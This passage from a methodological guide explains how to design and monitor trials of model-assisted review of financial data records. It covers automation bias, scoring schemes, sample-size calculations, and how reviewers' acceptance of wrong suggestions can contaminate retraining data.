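This mix contains far more errors than daily work, because the trial needs enough of each type. The team should report results by type and then weight them by how common each type is in practice. The weighted results are only approximate, because reviewers may behave differently when errors are rare.

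Medical trials also include many cases with wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues used 20 scans, half of which had at least one false finding by the software. Nine radiologists read every scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to establish trust, then 40 more, 12 of which were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. Practice records in a data trial should therefore include some wrong suggestions, or the practice may create too much trust.

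The software should assign records to trial arms and hide the scores in the reviewers' worklist. In a large study of breast-cancer screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer after seeing the AI's initial result in their worklist. This meant the cases read with and without the viewer were no longer comparable, so the researchers had to change their analysis.

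### Scoring the decisions

The team should define four outcomes before the trial starts:

- **Correct decisions:** the reviewer dismisses a true record, or identifies the wrong cell and either asks the bank about it or enters the right value.
- **Wrong suggestions accepted:** the share of wrong suggested values that the reviewer enters.
- **True records changed:** the share of true but unusual records in which the reviewer "corrects" a value.
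- **Time:** the time from opening the record to the final decision, without waiting for replies.

An unnecessary inquiry counts as an incorrect decision but not as a changed record, because it wastes time without damaging the data. If a suggestion is a range, the team has to record whether the reviewer entered a value within that range.

For reliance, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses four categories:

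| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| AI wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

A study of visual inspection offers a useful way to score the explanations themselves. Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed 32 people product images with a model's prediction and an explanation. Participants said whether the prediction was correct and whether the explanation helped. The researchers then sorted the 582 responses:

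- **Effective:** the person found the explanation at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly.
- **Misleading:** the person found it at least partly helpful but judged the prediction wrongly.
- **Useless:** the person did not find it helpful or was unsure about the prediction.

Their own method's explanations were effective in 73.5% of responses and misleading in 3.1%. For Anomaly-OV, which explains its predictions in text, the figures were 60.7% and 11.7%. People rated the two methods helpful or partly helpful almost equally often (84.2% and 81.7%), so helpfulness ratings alone would have hidden most of the difference.

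The score can be high even if reviewers check nothing. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every prediction and calls every explanation helpful will produce 90% effective responses. A data trial should therefore calculate the three shares separately for right and wrong explanations. It also needs a score-only arm, which the inspection study lacked, to measure how many of those decisions people would have got right without explanations.

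### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose reviewers are right 75% of the time with the score alone, and the team wants to detect a rise to 80%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of decisions per arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20] / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

This assumes that all decisions are independent. In reality, some reviewers are better than others, so 50 decisions by one person contain less information than 50 by different people. If each reviewer works in only one arm and makes *m* decisions, *n* has to be multiplied by

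1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between two decisions by the same reviewer. With *m* = 50 and *ρ* = 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so each arm needs about 3,760 decisions from 76 reviewers. Asking each person for more decisions helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited decisions, each arm would need at least 55 reviewers.

Few institutions have that many reviewers, so it is better for every reviewer to work in all four arms. The team can prepare four sets of 60 records and divide the reviewers into four groups. Each group reviews all four sets, one per arm, and each set is assigned to a different arm for each group. This way, nobody sees a record twice and every record appears equally often in each arm. The order of the arms should also vary, because reviewers learn as they go.

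Differences in general skill then largely cancel out. If the screen helps everyone about equally, the number of decisions needed falls to *n*(1 − *ρ*), or about 1,040 per arm. Comparing each arm with the one before it requires three tests, and using a stricter significance level for these raises the number to about 1,380. Twenty-four reviewers who each check 60 records per arm would provide 1,440 decisions per arm. At three minutes per record, each reviewer would need 12 hours across the four arms.

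A team of six would give only 360 decisions per arm, enough to detect a rise of about eight points in a single comparison. If some reviewers benefit much more than others, both designs need more people. A small team may learn more by pooling its trial with other institutions, or by focusing on how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions, where the effect may be larger.

### Warning signs in use

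A good trial result may not last, because the data, the model and reviewers' habits all change. The team should monitor at least these signs:

| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One column is nearly always flagged | The column is unpredictable, or its format has changed | Compare dismissals by column |
| Reviewers accept almost every suggestion | They have stopped checking | Plant a few suggestions known to be wrong |
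| The same past records keep appearing | Their position makes them close to many others, or the search includes the wrong cell | Count appearances and verify the most frequent records again |
| The same record gets a new explanation after retraining | The model now relies on other columns | Run the old and new models on a fixed set of records |
| Inquiries to banks fall sharply | The data has improved, or reviewers trust the expected value instead | Verify a random sample of corrections |
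| Users find errors that nobody flagged | The model treats a repeated error as normal | Search for similar records that were not flagged |

The second sign is easy to quantify. If tests show that 40% of suggestions are right but reviewers accept 95%, at least 55 of every 100 suggestions put a wrong value into the table. Planted suggestions need a safeguard that restores the original values before anyone uses the data.

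Disagreement between reviewers is not necessarily a warning sign. The auditors in Hamelers's study agreed on only 15 of 25 shared invoices. Cases that reviewers disagree on need a second opinion or outside evidence before anyone treats the verdict as the truth.

### Retraining the detector on reviewers' verdicts

Reviewers' decisions can teach the detector which oddities matter. Cagala and colleagues tested such a feedback loop on the Bundesbank's investment-fund data. In each reporting period, it works as follows:

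1. An unsupervised detector scores the new records and selects the top 5%.
2. A second model, trained on earlier verdicts, chooses 30, 100 or 300 of these for experts.
3. The experts label them as errors or not.
4. The second model trains on the new labels before the next period.

The second model can select the records it predicts are most likely to be errors, or those whose predictions are least certain. It performed better when experts labelled the uncertain records, averaging 0.33 precision and 0.59 recall, compared with 0.14 and 0.48 when they labelled the likely errors. But a reviewer who sees only uncertain cases will miss some obvious errors, so a daily list should contain both kinds.

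Cagala and colleagues also let the second model label records itself when its score was above 90%. This helped little because its labels were poor. Records outside the top 5% never reach an expert. Adding a few random records each period would give the model a chance to learn about errors the detector misses, although most of these records would be correct.

The source of a verdict matters too. The ECB's securities database keeps a log of each value before and after a change, and Mougan and colleagues trained models on more than a million such changes. Most came from a tool that corrects many records at once. The models did worse on several types of error that reviewers had corrected individually:

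| Column | Precision and recall, all corrections | Precision and recall, individual review |
|---|---|---|
| Issue date | 0.96, 0.67 | 0, 0 |
| Instrument class | 0.74, 1.00 | 0.25, 0.37 |
| Amount outstanding | 0.41, 0.76 | 0.50, 0.23 |
| Security status | 0.46, 0.80 | 0.46, 0.75 |

These scores measure whether the model predicted that someone would change a record, not whether the change was right. If reviewers start following the model's suggestions, the scores can rise even as the data gets worse.

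### How accepted mistakes spread

Suppose the model flags 100 holdings that look like (4, 0, 0). Ten are errors and 90 are true but unusual. Reviewers correct all ten errors, but they also accept the suggested value for 18 of the true records. The log now lists 28 records as errors, though 18 of them (64%) were true. A model trained on this log learns that such holdings usually need correcting, and a denoising autoencoder trained on the "corrected" records learns to replace a true 4 with 0. The next true holding of this kind may then get a stronger flag.

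*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this process with data on about 31,000 intensive-care patients. A model predicted which patients would die. Whenever it wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the false prediction became the label in the next round of training. This imitates cases where doctors withhold treatment and the patient then dies.

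The model's false-positive rate started at 20% and kept rising over repeated updates with full trust. The researchers reset the alarm threshold after each update to hold the rate at 20% on the available data, but that data contained the false labels. The model's AUC, which measures only how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, stayed stable, so a team monitoring only the AUC would have missed the increase.

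Sceptical doctors greatly reduced the effect. Updating on only the newest data made the effect worse, while including the original training data slowed it. In a separate test that followed the data over the years, a model that was never updated did better than one updated on its own errors, but worse than one updated on correct new labels. Stopping all updates therefore avoids the contamination but gives up the benefit of new data.

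A data team can do better than either by limiting which verdicts it uses:

- Keep the reported value, the suggested value, the final value and the evidence for every decision.
- Train on corrections that the reporting bank or another outside source has confirmed, and leave out those that rest only on the model's suggestion.
- Include true but unusual records that somebody has confirmed, so that the model learns to leave them alone.
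- Test every new model on a fixed set of records that people verified without seeing any suggestion, and compare false flags as well as rankings.

A drawback of the second rule is that banks may confirm mainly the errors that are easiest to check. A bank's confirmation is also weaker evidence if the inquiry included the model's suggested value. For the cases it wants to train on, the team can ask the bank to report the value again without showing it the suggestion.
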